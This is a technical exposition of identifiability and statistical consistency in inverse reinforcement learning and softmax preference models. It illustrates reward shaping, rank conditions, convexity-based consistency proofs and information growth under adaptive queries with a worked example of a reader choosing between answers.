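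Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove the converse in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed probabilities and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The choices leave the rewards with one degree of freedom per state. With m states and k actions, there are mk rewards to find but only m(k − 1) independent choice probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to one.

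### A reader who plans ahead

The reader now faces a stream of questions and, for each one, chooses between A, which is long and cites a source, and B, which is brief. Reading A takes so long that the reader is hurried at the next question, while reading B leaves the reader relaxed. A relaxed reader values A at ln 3 and B at ln 2, as before. A hurried reader values either answer at −ln 4. The discount factor is 1/2.

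The values that solve the equations are V(relaxed) = ln 9 and V(hurried) = 0. The last column of the table shows the reward after shaping with Φ = V.

| State | Answer | Next state | True reward | Q | Probability | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | A | Hurried | ln 3 | ln 3 | 1/3 | ln(1/3) |
| Relaxed | B | Relaxed | ln 2 | ln 6 | 2/3 | ln(2/3) |
| Hurried | A | Hurried | −ln 4 | ln(1/4) | 1/4 | ln(1/4) |
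| Hurried | B | Relaxed | −ln 4 | ln(3/4) | 3/4 | ln(3/4) |

The relaxed reader likes A more than B but picks it only a third of the time, because choosing A leads to hurry later. An analyst who fits the one-step model, which ignores the future, will conclude that the reader prefers B. Zhu and colleagues point out more generally that a model fitted to choices of this kind estimates Q, not the reward.

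The true and shaped rewards have the same population loss, but they make different predictions if the environment changes. Suppose the reader gets more time, so that either answer leads to the relaxed state. The future is then the same for both answers. A relaxed reader will choose A with probability 3/5, but the shaped reward still predicts 1/3.

### Information that settles the reward

One remedy is to use an action whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. If B is such an action, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives one equation for v in each state. The equation for the relaxed state is ln 2 = ln(2/3) + v(relaxed)/2, so v(relaxed) = ln 9. The other equation gives v(hurried) = 0, and the formula then gives the rewards of A. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to cases where the analyst knows an average reward over the actions in each state.

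The known reward has to be correct. In the one-step model, setting the reward of B to zero in every choice set is a harmless convention. Here it would make the reward of A −0.63 when the reader is relaxed, as if the reader liked A less than B. Economists often set the reward of an "outside option", such as buying nothing, to zero. In a dynamic model, that is a factual claim about the option's reward in every state.

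The analyst can also restrict the form of the reward, for example by making it depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward is unique up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action. The data can contradict this restriction. In the example, each answer leads to the same next state whether the reader is relaxed or hurried, so a state-only reward would produce the same odds of A against B in both states, but the actual odds are 1 to 2 and 1 to 3.

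With a linear reward, shaping causes ambiguity only if the features can express the shaping term. Suppose the analyst knows that a hurried reader values both answers equally, and so uses a single feature for "hurried". Shaping must then add the same amount to both hurried rewards, which requires Φ(relaxed) = Φ(hurried). It can therefore only add the same constant to all the rewards, and only if the features can express a constant.

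A third remedy is to observe choices made under the same reward in two environments, or with two discount factors. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn an earlier condition by Cao and colleagues into a rank check. For each action a, let T₁ and T₂ be the transition probability matrices in the two environments, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. They place I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side for each action, then stack the results for all actions. With m states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2m − 1. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward differently in the two environments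 can produce the same new reward.

Giving the reader more time creates a suitable second environment, since the stacked matrix has rank 3 and m is 2. The odds of choosing A there are 3 to 2, so A's reward exceeds B's by ln 1.5 when the reader is relaxed. Together with the odds of 1 to 2 in the original environment, this implies that being relaxed is worth ln 9 more than being hurried, and only a constant remains unknown.

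The check is simpler if only the discount factor differs. The analyst subtracts the transition table of each remaining action from that of one reference action and stacks the differences into a matrix, which must have rank m − 1. The example passes this test too. In practice, it is hard to find two people with the same rewards and temperature but different, known discount factors.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather. The person's actions never affect the weather, so a bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy. The bonus therefore cancels when policies are compared, just as the feature "the question is about medicine" cancelled within every choice set.

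### What converges

If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, a planner's choices over a fixed number of steps amount to one large softmax choice. Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory gives exp(return − V(s₀)), so the person in effect picks one trajectory from all those that start in s₀. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted weights in this model, known as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With probability at least 1 − δ,

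‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C √( N²(d + ln(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + λB² )

N is the largest number of trajectories available from any starting state, B is a limit on the length of the weight vector, λ is any positive number, and C and κ are constants that do not depend on n. The norm on the left weights each direction by how much the summed features of the available trajectories differ along it, plus λ. In directions where they differ, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the features can express a shaping term that cancels from every comparison, the summed features do not differ in the direction of that term, and the bound does not imply convergence there.

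N can be very large. Two actions at each of ten steps give 1,024 trajectories. Because N is squared, keeping the first term at a given size then takes about a million times as many observations as with N = 1. This is only an upper bound, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each choice into pairwise comparisons could improve it.

Li, Yang and Wang (2023) treat the choices step by step in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They fit Q by minimising log loss, then recover the reward by regressing Q(s, a) − γV(s′) on the features. To make Q unique, they assume that some reference action has Q = 0 in every state. This is stronger than assuming zero immediate reward, because Q also includes the value of what happens afterwards.

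Some quantities converge to their true values even when the reward is not identifiable. Van der Laan and colleagues show that using ln P(a | s) as the reward gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies. If the person starts relaxed, always choosing B has a true return of ln 4, and always choosing A has a true return of ln(3/4). With ln P as the reward, these returns become ln(4/9) and ln(1/12). The difference between the two policies is ln(16/3), or about 1.67, in both cases. The result holds only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the person made the choices.

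The estimators combine flexible machine-learning models of the choice and transition probabilities with a correction for the bias caused by errors in those models. If the models improve quickly enough with more data, the estimates have errors of order 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and an approximately normal distribution, so analysts can compute confidence intervals. The same holds for estimates of features of the reward once a correct normalisation has determined the reward. The theory requires every action to have a probability above some positive minimum in every state.

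### What the analyst must know about the environment

When people compare trajectories by summed reward, the analyst can fit the reward from the compared trajectories alone. Models of regret or planned actions also involve the value of future states, so the analyst needs the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues note that these can be estimated consistently by the fraction of times s′ came next when the person took action a in state s. This works if the record shows the full state and the person keeps returning to every state, because a softmax planner eventually tries every action in each state.

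Counting observed transitions shows how the environment behaves, but a person's choices depend on the transition probabilities they believe, which may be different. A reader who doesn't realise that long answers cause hurry would choose the long answer, A, more often, and a model that assumed the reader's beliefs were correct would overestimate how much they like it.

Errors in estimated transitions also affect the rank checks. Rolland and colleagues warn that small perturbations can change a matrix's rank, so an estimated matrix may pass when the true one would fail. Cao and colleagues recommend checking that the second-smallest singular value is not tiny compared with the largest. The smallest is always zero because a constant can be added to the reward.

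When the reward depends on the next state as well as the action, choices of actions reveal only the average reward over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits perfectly under the old transitions can imply any expected reward for states and actions whose transitions have changed.

The discount factor γ usually has to come from outside the data. The formula of Cao and colleagues gives a perfectly fitting reward for every 0 ≤ γ < 1, so without restrictions on the reward, one cannot detect a wrong γ from the log loss. In the example, assuming γ = 0 gives exactly the shaped rewards in the table, which reverse the reader's preference between A and B.

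## Why the fitted weights converge

When choices do not affect later options, as in the running example, the fitted weights are consistent under a few conditions. The proof uses the law of large numbers and the shape of the log loss.

### The theorem

Suppose that:

- the choice sets are independent draws from one distribution, with at most k options each, and the person chooses from each one independently;
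- no feature vector is longer than some fixed number R;
- the softmax model is well specified, meaning that the person chooses x from S with probability P(x | S; w*) for some finite w*;
- the weights are identifiable, meaning that the feature differences within choice sets span the feature space.

Under these conditions, as n grows, the probability that the log loss has a finite minimiser tends to 1, and the fitted weights ŵ converge in probability to w*. The theorem assumes that the number of features d stays fixed, so it does not cover a model that gives every new answer its own score, because the number of weights would grow with the data.

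The theorem needs a statement about existence because a small sample may have no best-fitting weights. If the reader never picks C, for instance, the log loss keeps falling as both weights grow, a pattern called separation. The chance that the reader leaves at least one answer unpicked is 18% in 10 choices from {A, B, C} and about 1 in 56,000 in 60 choices.

### The true weights minimise the population loss

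Write M(w) for the population loss, and consider a single choice set S. The person picks x with probability P(x | S; w*), so the expected loss at w exceeds the expected loss at w* by

Σ P(x | S; w*) ln [P(x | S; w*) / P(x | S; w)], with the sum over all x in S

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The excess loss D(w) = M(w) − M(w*) is the average of this divergence over choice sets, weighted by how often each set occurs.

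The divergence is never negative. To see this, let t(x) be P(x | S; w) / P(x | S; w*), and use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Then

Σ P(x | S; w*) ln t(x) ≤ Σ P(x | S; w*) (t(x) − 1) = Σ P(x | S; w) − Σ P(x | S; w*) = 1 − 1 = 0

and the divergence is minus the left-hand side. In the example, all-zero weights give each answer a probability of 1/3, so their excess loss is

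(1/2) ln(3/2) + (1/3) ln 1 + (1/6) ln(1/2) = 0.203 + 0 − 0.116 = 0.087

The term for C is negative because the all-zero weights overstate its probability, but the loss on A outweighs this gain.

D(w) can be zero only if t(x) = 1 throughout, which means w and w* give the same probabilities on essentially every choice set that occurs. If the weights are identifiable, no other vector gives the same probabilities as w*, so w* is the only minimiser of M. Newey and McFadden call this the information inequality in their 1994 handbook chapter, *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*. They point out that identifiability guarantees a unique optimum for maximum likelihood, but not for estimators in general.

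Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, for pairwise choices, the population loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence, even if the true probabilities do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they do follow it, any minimiser reproduces the true probabilities for almost every pair compared in the data. Recovering the weights from those probabilities, and so predicting choices between other pairs, also requires the spanning condition on the features.

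### The log loss is convex

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a smooth function, this means that it never curves downwards in any direction. The loss on one choice is

−ln P(x | S; w) = ln Σ exp(w·φ(y)) − w·φ(x)

Its gradient is m − φ(x), where m is the average feature vector under the model's choice probabilities. Differentiating again removes the term in φ(x) and leaves the matrix

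Σ P(y | S; w) (φ(y) − m)(φ(y) − m)ᵀ

which is the covariance of the features under those probabilities. Its curvature in a direction v is the variance of v·φ(y), and a variance cannot be negative. The log loss is an average of such functions, so it is convex for every data set, whatever the person chose and whether or not the softmax model is correct.

The average of these covariances over choice sets is the information matrix, which gives the curvature of M. Because the softmax model gives every option a positive probability, M has zero curvature in a direction v only if v·φ is the same for all the options in almost every choice set. The spanning condition fails exactly when such a direction exists. So for the softmax model with a linear reward, the weights are identifiable if and only if M curves upwards in every direction.

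In the example, the reader picks a sourced answer with probability 1/2 and a brief one with probability 1/3. The variances of the two features are therefore 1/4 and 2/9. No answer in {A, B, C} has both features, so their covariance is 0 − (1/2)(1/3) = −1/6, and the information matrix at w* is

[[1/4, −1/6], [−1/6, 2/9]]

The Hessian of the loss at w* has eigenvalues 0.403 and 0.069, both positive. The smaller one corresponds to a direction close to (0.68, 0.74), in which both weights rise. Moving in that direction mainly changes how often the model predicts C, the answer the reader picks least. The curvature at w* also gives a fair estimate of the loss farther away. If the curvature were the same everywhere, the excess loss of the all-zero weights would be 0.077, and the actual value is 0.087.

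### From the population loss to the log loss

For any fixed w, the losses on the n choices are independent draws with mean M(w). Each loss lies between 0 and ln k + 2R‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the mean is finite. By the law of large numbers, L(w) converges in probability to M(w).

Convergence at each fixed w is not enough, because ŵ depends on the data. The log loss could have a deep dip that moved with every new choice, so that L converged at each fixed w but its minimiser did not. To rule this out, L has to be close to M at all the weights in a region at once, which is called uniform convergence.

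On a bounded region, uniform convergence follows from the bound on the features. The gradient m − φ(x) has length at most 2R, so moving w by a distance δ changes L and M by at most 2Rδ each. We can cover the region with a finite grid so that every point is within δ of a grid point. With high probability, L is close to M at all the grid points once n is large. Between grid points, the gap can grow by at most 4Rδ, which a fine enough grid makes as small as desired. *Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes* (Hjort and Pollard, 2011) uses a more general lemma that does not require a bounded gradient: if convex functions converge at every point of an open region, they converge uniformly on every closed and bounded part of it.

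The example shows why the region has to be bounded. There the gap is

L(w) − M(w) = −(nA/n − 1/2)w₁ − (nB/n − 1/3)w₂

For the 60 choices with 27 A's and 21 B's, the gap equals 0.05w₁ − 0.017w₂. It is at most 0.053 for weights of length at most 1, but it can be arbitrarily large over the whole plane.

Convexity deals with the weights outside the region. Choose any margin of error ε, and consider the sphere of weights at distance exactly ε from w*. The excess loss D is continuous and positive on this sphere, so it has a smallest value there, h, which is also positive. With probability tending to 1, L and M differ by less than h/2 everywhere on and inside the sphere. For every u on the sphere, this gives

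L(u) > M(u) − h/2 ≥ M(w*) + h/2 > L(w*)

Now take any w outside the sphere. The straight line from w* to w crosses the sphere at some point u = (1 − t)w* + tw, with t between 0 and 1. By convexity,

L(u) ≤ (1 − t)L(w*) + tL(w)

If L(w) were no greater than L(w*), the right-hand side would be no greater than L(w*) either, which contradicts L(u) > L(w*). So the log loss is higher than L(w*) at every point on or outside the sphere. The sphere and its interior form a closed and bounded set, and L is continuous, so L has a minimum there. That minimum is the lowest value of L anywhere, and every minimiser is within ε of w*. Since ε can be any positive number, this proves both parts of the theorem.

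In the example, h is about 0.008 for ε = 0.5. If the vector of errors in the observed shares of A and B is shorter than h/ε, or 0.016, the log loss must exceed L(w*) everywhere on the circle of radius 0.5. For the 60 choices, the vector has length 0.053, too long for the argument to apply, yet the fitted weights are only 0.32 from w*. The argument shows that the fitted weights converge but is a poor guide to how fast they do so.

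### Other routes to consistency

Abraham Wald published the prototype for such theorems in 1949. In Newey and McFadden's modern version, the population loss must be continuous and have a unique minimum at the true weights w*, the log loss must converge to it uniformly, and the set of permitted weights must be compact (closed and bounded). Compactness ensures that, outside any small neighbourhood of w*, the population loss exceeds its minimum by at least some fixed amount. Once the log loss is close enough to the population loss everywhere, the weights that minimise the log loss must lie in that neighbourhood.

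This argument does not use convexity, so it also covers models whose loss has many local minima, but the analyst needs to know a bound on the true weights. In the example, the true weights w* are (1.10, 0.69), which have length 1.30. If the analyst allowed only weights of length up to 1, the fitted weights would converge to about (0.88, 0.48) instead. A large bound would do no harm, but choosing one without using the data is awkward, and Newey and McFadden note that analysts often ignore the requirement.

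They also prove a theorem that does not need that condition. It assumes that the log-likelihood is concave (equivalently, that the log loss is convex), that the log loss converges at each point, and that w* is the unique minimiser of the limit and lies in the interior of a convex set of permitted weights. The softmax theorem above is a special case, as are probit models, which have normal noise. *Concavity and Estimation* (Haberman, 1989) gives simplified conditions for estimators that maximise averages of concave functions. Hjort and Pollard use convexity to derive both the consistency of the estimates and their approximate normal distribution from the same argument.

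McFadden (1974) studied the softmax model, which he called conditional logit. His rank condition applies to the features after subtracting their average within each choice set, so it amounts to the spanning condition. In *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions*, Reverdy and Leonard (2016) cite that work for part of their proof and use Newey and McFadden's theorem for concave objectives to prove consistency. They want an automated system to infer an operator's intuitions from the operator's choices.

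Reverdy and Leonard's identifiability condition needs a correction, however. For each choice, they form a matrix whose columns are the options' feature vectors, but replace the last column with zeros. They multiply this matrix by its transpose, average over choices, and treat the weights as identifiable if the result has only positive eigenvalues. Suppose the only feature is "the question is about medicine" and every question is medical. The average is positive, so the weight passes the test, but both answers to each question have a probability of 1/2 whatever the weight. A weight can also fail the test even though the choices determine it. Suppose the only feature is "cites a source", and each choice is between one sourced answer and one unsourced answer. If the sourced answer always comes last, the matrix contains only zeros, so the weight fails. Subtracting the last option's features from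 every column, instead of replacing the last column with zeros, fixes both problems. For {A, B, C} the correction makes no difference if C comes last, because both of C's features are zero.

Reverdy and Leonard illustrate the convergence with simulations. In one, a simulated person chooses among ten options according to a single weight, and they generate 100 data sets for each sample size. With fewer than 50 choices, the average estimate is too high. With more than 100, the spread of the estimates closely matches the large-sample theory. A consistent estimator can be biased in small samples, provided that the bias fades as the number of choices grows.

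Some older proofs concern the roots of the likelihood equations, which are the points where the gradient of the likelihood is zero. Harald Cramér used a Taylor expansion to show that one such root converges to the truth. Kraft and LeCam (1956) objected, with examples, that the existence of a consistent root does not establish that the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent. Newey and McFadden note that the likelihood equations for the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, can have many roots even in large samples, although the global maximum is consistent. The softmax model with a linear reward avoids this difficulty because its log loss is convex, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum.

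### What fails without each assumption

If the weights are not identifiable, M attains its minimum along a whole line or plane, so h, the smallest excess loss on the sphere, is zero. If the only choices are between A and B, the fitted difference w₁ − w₂ still converges to ln 1.5, but the data don't determine the sum w₁ + w₂. Redner's *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions* (1981) extended Wald's results to such cases, including clustering with an unknown number of clusters. Here one can hope for convergence to the set of parameters that give the true distribution, but not to any particular member of it.

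If the softmax model is wrong, no w* gives the true choice probabilities, so the excess loss is no longer a divergence from the model's probabilities at w*. The log loss is still convex, though, and the law of large numbers still applies. If M has a unique finite minimiser, the same argument about the sphere shows that the fitted weights converge to it. They may converge as smoothly as they would if the model were right, so stable estimates are not evidence that it is.

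The law of large numbers can fail if the choices are not independent. In an extreme case, the reader might choose once from {A, B, C} and then copy that first choice every time. The share of A would stay at 0 or 1, and the log loss would never approach M. Newey and McFadden point out that Wald's argument still works under milder dependence if the data are stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that their statistical pattern does not change over time and that long-run averages equal expected values. If an experimenter fixes the choice sets in advance, or selects them in response to earlier choices, convergence requires a separate condition on how varied the sets are.

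The limit on the length of feature vectors is stronger than necessary. The loss on a choice is at most ln k plus 2‖w‖ times the length of the longest feature vector in the set, so the mean loss is finite if that length has a finite mean. Hjort and Pollard's lemma then gives uniform convergence without the grid. Without some limit of this kind, rare options with enormous features could make the population loss infinite at some weights, and the log loss would have no finite limit there. For probit, Newey and McFadden assume that the squares of the features have finite means, because a probit loss can grow with the square of the reward difference.

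The linear reward makes the log loss convex, so convexity is not listed as a separate assumption. If the reward is not linear in its parameters, as with a neural network, the log loss may be higher everywhere on the sphere than at its centre but fall again somewhere far outside it. The analyst must then use Wald's approach and also find the global minimum. Newey and McFadden warn that standard search algorithms may stop at a local minimum, to which the theorem does not apply.

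### Vapnik's theory and convergence of the loss

Machine-learning researchers often use "consistent" to mean only that the loss converges. In Vapnik's (1995) theory of empirical risk minimisation, a method is consistent if its expected loss on new data from the same source approaches the lowest loss the model can achieve.

Uniform convergence is the central condition here too. Suppose that L and M differ by at most η at every permitted w, and let w° be the permitted weights with the lowest population loss. Then

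M(ŵ) ≤ L(ŵ) + η ≤ L(w°) + η ≤ M(w°) + 2η

The middle step holds because ŵ minimises L. If η tends to zero as n grows, the population loss of ŵ tends to the best possible value. The argument does not require the softmax model to be correct or the weights to be identifiable. It applies to the choices between A and B, where the loss converges to 0.673 nats even if the fitting program returns a different point on the line of minimisers each time.

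Much of Vapnik's theory concerns which models are simple enough for uniform convergence to hold whatever the distribution of the data. Uniform convergence holds for a linear reward with a fixed number of bounded features on any bounded set of weights, by the grid argument, but fails on the whole weight space, as the formula for the gap in the example shows. We must therefore show separately that ŵ stays within a bounded set, which follows from convexity when the weights are identifiable.

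Convergence of the loss implies convergence of the weights only if w* is the only minimiser of M and the loss at weights far from w* does not come arbitrarily close to the minimum. The second condition does not follow from the first. For example, if the reward difference between two answers is w/(1 + w²) and the true w is 0, no other w makes the answers equally likely, but w = 1,000 comes close, giving one of them a probability of 0.50025. If w = 0.001 fits a sample best, w = 1,000 fits it equally well, so the fitted w could be far from the true value even though its population loss is close to the minimum.

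For a finite number of possible outcomes, the encyclopedia entry *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* states the extra requirement in another way. The map from parameters to probabilities must have a continuous inverse, so that nearly correct probabilities imply nearly correct parameters. The entry cites Kraft and LeCam for a case where the estimate fails without this property. In the running example, the inverse is the log-ratio formula for the fitted weights, with probabilities in place of counts. It is continuous when all three probabilities are positive.

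In the softmax model, convexity supplies the separation. Since D(w*) = 0, applying the definition of convexity to D along the line from w* to a point w outside the sphere gives

D(w) ≥ h‖w − w*‖ / ε

The excess loss therefore grows at least in proportion to the distance from w*. In the example, any weights with an excess loss below 0.008 lie within 0.5 of the true weights. The weights fitted to the 60 choices have an excess loss of about 0.006, so they are within that distance.

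A guarantee about the loss can be enough if the loss measures errors in the reward directly. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) assume that the analyst has examples of people's behaviour paired with the true rewards. They train a model to predict the reward of a state from the behaviour, and prove that under standard assumptions its predictions approach the best that the behaviour allows. The model's weights have no true values to recover, and the analyst need not assume that people choose by softmax. However, the guarantee holds only if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour, even the best prediction cannot distinguish them. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is their average, weighted by how likely each reward is given that behaviour.

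## How varied the observed choices must be

The convergence theorem assumes that the choice sets are independent draws from one distribution, but real choice sets often aren't. A survey designer fixes the questions in advance, a shop changes its stock, and a developer may pick each new pair of responses based on earlier answers. The fitted weights can still converge, as long as the choices keep adding information about every combination of the weights.

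The total information is the sum, over all n choices, of the covariance of the features under the true choice probabilities. For pairwise choices, let aᵢ be the feature difference in choice i and pᵢ the probability that the person picks the first option. Then

Jₙ = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) aᵢaᵢᵀ, with the sum over i = 1, …, n

For a unit vector v, the information about v·w is vᵀJₙv = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·aᵢ)². Its minimum over all such v is the smallest eigenvalue of Jₙ, written λmin. The growing-information condition requires λmin to tend to infinity with n. If the choice sets are independent draws from one distribution and the weights are identifiable, λmin grows in proportion to n, but the condition also allows much slower growth.

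### When one comparison is rare

Suppose the reader makes n choices, of which m are from {A, C} and the rest from {A, B}. The {A, B} choices determine ŵ₁ − ŵ₂, and only the {A, C} choices show how large ŵ₁ itself is. The reader picks A over C with probability 3/4, so each of these choices adds (3/4)(1/4) = 3/16 to the information about w₁. The standard error of ŵ₁, which is the typical size of its error, is therefore about

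√(16 / (3m))

For a given m, the standard error of ŵ₁ does not depend on the total number of choices, n. With m = 12 it is 0.67, whether the reader makes a hundred choices or a million. This ignores the 3% chance that the reader picks A all 12 times, which would make ŵ₁ infinite. The weight on brevity, ŵ₂, is estimated no more precisely, because it equals ŵ₁ minus a difference that the {A, B} choices measure accurately. The table gives the standard error of ŵ₁ for three ways of setting m.

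| Total choices n | m = 12 | m = √n | m = n/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

With m = √n, the share of {A, C} choices tends to zero, so the average information per choice approaches a matrix with a zero eigenvalue. The theorem for independent draws doesn't cover this case. The total information still grows without limit, and both weights converge, but slowly. Halving the error takes 16 times as many choices, compared with four times as many when m is a fixed share of n.

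### Why no estimator can do without growing information

Suppose that along some direction v of length 1, the squared feature differences (v·aᵢ)² add up to at most K, however large n is. (If the smallest eigenvalue of Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ stays below K for every n, such a direction exists. The worst directions for n = 1, 2, 3, … all have length 1, so some subsequence of them converges, and its limit will serve as v.)

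The true weights w* and the rival weights w′ = w* + tv give log-odds that differ by t(v·aᵢ) in choice i. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions for that choice is at most t²(v·aᵢ)²/8, because the curvature of the loss in the log-odds, p(1 − p), never exceeds 1/4. The choices are independent, so the divergences add up to at most t²K/8 over the whole record.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions with divergence D give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). Taking t = 2/√K makes D at most 1/2, so the two probabilities differ by at most 1/2. A consistent estimator would land closer to w* than to w′ with probability tending to 1 if w* were true and to 0 if w′ were true. The difference would then tend to 1, so no estimator can be consistent for both. The same proof covers larger choice sets if v·aᵢ is replaced by the range of v·φ within each set.

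In the example with m = 12, one rival set of weights, (0, −0.41), describes a reader who doesn't care about sources and dislikes brevity, yet it predicts the same choices from {A, B} as the true weights. Only the 12 choices from {A, C} can distinguish the two readers, since the true reader picks A three-quarters of the time and the rival picks it half the time. The rule with the lowest combined error rate is to select the true weights if A is chosen at least 8 times out of 12. This rule is wrong 16% of the time when the choices come from the true reader and 19% of the time when they come from the rival. More choices from {A, B} would not change either error rate.

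Lai, Robbins and Wei proved in 1979 that growing information is necessary and sufficient for least squares to be consistent when the questions are fixed in advance. Yatracos credits Wu (1981) with necessary conditions for consistency in nonlinear regression.

### When growing information is enough

If the features are bounded and the choice sets do not depend on the answers, growing information is also sufficient for the softmax model. The proof again uses a sphere of radius ε around w*. Let h be the step from w* to a point u on the sphere, and let s be the sum, over the n choices, of the chosen option's features minus their expected value at w*. A Taylor expansion of the log loss gives

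n[L(u) − L(w*)] ≥ (c/2) hᵀJₙh − h·s, with c = exp(−2Rε)

where R is the limit on the length of the feature vectors. The factor c appears because moving the weights by at most ε can lower the probability of an option by a factor of at most exp(2Rε), so the curvature cannot fall by more than that.

The term h·s is noise with mean zero and variance hᵀJₙh. Its typical size is therefore the square root of hᵀJₙh, while the curvature term grows in proportion to hᵀJₙh itself, which is at least ε²λmin. Applying Markov's inequality to all directions at once, the probability that the loss fails to exceed L(w*) somewhere on the sphere is at most

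4d·exp(4Rε) / (ε²λmin)

This tends to zero as λmin grows. When the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere, the fitted weights lie inside it by convexity, as before. The largest eigenvalue does not matter, so the choices can measure some directions far better than others.

Fahrmeir and Kaufmann (1985), in *Consistency and Asymptotic Normality of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, gave general conditions for a family of models that includes pairwise softmax choice. For features with a limited range, some of their conditions do not involve the unknown weights, so an analyst can check them without knowing w*. They also studied strong consistency, which means that as a single record of choices gets longer, its fitted weights converge to w* with probability 1. For this they needed a side condition. For some δ > 0, the ratio

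λmax^(1/2 + δ) / λmin

must stay bounded, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the total information. In the example, λmax grows like n and λmin like m, so m has to grow at least as fast as n^(1/2 + δ). The case m = √n just misses.

Chen, Hu and Ying (1999), in *Strong Consistency of Maximum Quasi-Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models*, removed this side condition for bounded features. They also showed why some limit on the features is necessary. Their counterexample, adapted to a reader choosing between answers, has one feature, the number of sources, with a true weight of 1. In choice i, the reader compares an answer that has i sources with one that has none. The squared feature differences add up to infinity, but the later choices are so predictable that they add almost no information, and the total information never exceeds 1.65. With probability about 0.0015, the reader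 picks the unsourced answer in the first three choices and the sourced answer in all the others. The fitted weight then stays below 1/2 however many choices are observed. So when features are unbounded, checking the feature differences alone is not enough.

### Queries that depend on earlier answers

Data are adaptive if each new choice set can depend on earlier choices. A developer who compares responses from a model already trained on earlier choices is collecting adaptive data, even without meaning to run an experiment. The proof above fails for adaptive data because an unlucky run of answers can change which questions come next, so the noise s and the information Jₙ are no longer separate.

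According to Chen and colleagues, *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* (Lai and Wei, 1982) gives a counterexample for linear regression in which the information grows without limit but the estimates do not converge to the true values. This can happen when y = α + βx + noise and each new x is set to the average of the earlier x's plus c times the average of the earlier noise terms. After a run of positive noise, the next x is higher than usual, but the noise in the next y is zero on average. The new y therefore looks low compared with the earlier ones, and least squares attributes this to the higher x. The estimated slope converges to β − 1/c. This rule is artificial because an experimenter cannot see the noise, but any rule that uses earlier values of y to choose x reacts partly to noise.

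Under this rule, the information about the slope grows only like ln n. Lai and Wei proved that least squares is strongly consistent for adaptive data if

λmin / ln λmax → ∞

where the eigenvalues are now those of Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ, and that this condition is sharp for linear regression. Chen and colleagues extended the result to models that include pairwise softmax choice, again with bounded features. With bounded features, λmax grows no faster than n, so it is enough for λmin to grow faster than ln n. Since ln n is only 13.8 at a million choices, this is a mild requirement. In the example, m = √n easily meets it.

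Adaptive queries can nevertheless nearly fail the condition when they concentrate on one point. Chen and colleagues discuss experiments that search for the dose at which half the subjects respond. An analyst could use the same method to find the brevity b at which the reader finds an unsourced answer as attractive as a sourced answer with no brevity. The analyst lowers b by c/(2i) if the reader picks the brief answer in choice i, and raises it by the same amount otherwise. b approaches w₁/w₂, about 1.58, so the feature differences (1, −b) come to point in nearly the same direction. The analyst learns the ratio of the weights quickly but little about their overall size.

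Whether the choices vary enough for the theorem to apply depends on c. If c is below 2/w₂, which is 2.89 here, the information about the size of the weights grows like n^(1 − cw₂/2), and the fitted weights converge. The exponent is 0.65 when c = 1. If c is above 2.89, b settles so quickly that the information grows only like ln n, and the theorem no longer applies.

A related problem arises in control engineering when a controller acts as if its current estimates were exact. Pronzato notes that the settings it chooses may converge to the wrong values, and that researchers have suggested adding random disturbances to prevent this. Similarly, an analyst can draw some preference queries at random from a list of pairs whose feature differences span the space. If query i is random with probability 1/√i, about 2√n of the first n queries will be random, which is enough to satisfy the condition.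 With probability 1/i, only about ln n will be random, and these alone would not satisfy it.

Confidence intervals need more than consistency. For adaptive data, Lai and Wei's proof that the errors are approximately normal also requires the suitably rescaled information matrix to approach a non-random limit.

### Error averaged over the compared pairs

Some error bounds hold whether or not the information grows in every direction. For pairwise choices, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

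‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

This has the same form as their bound for trajectories. C is again a constant, λ is any positive number, and B and L limit the lengths of the weight vector and the feature vectors. The norm of an error h = ŵ − w* is √(hᵀ(Σ + λI)h), where Σ is the average of aᵢaᵢᵀ over the compared pairs. The constant γ = 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)) is the variance of a choice whose log-odds are LB. It falls quickly as LB rises, and at LB = 5 the factor 1/γ in the bound is about 150.

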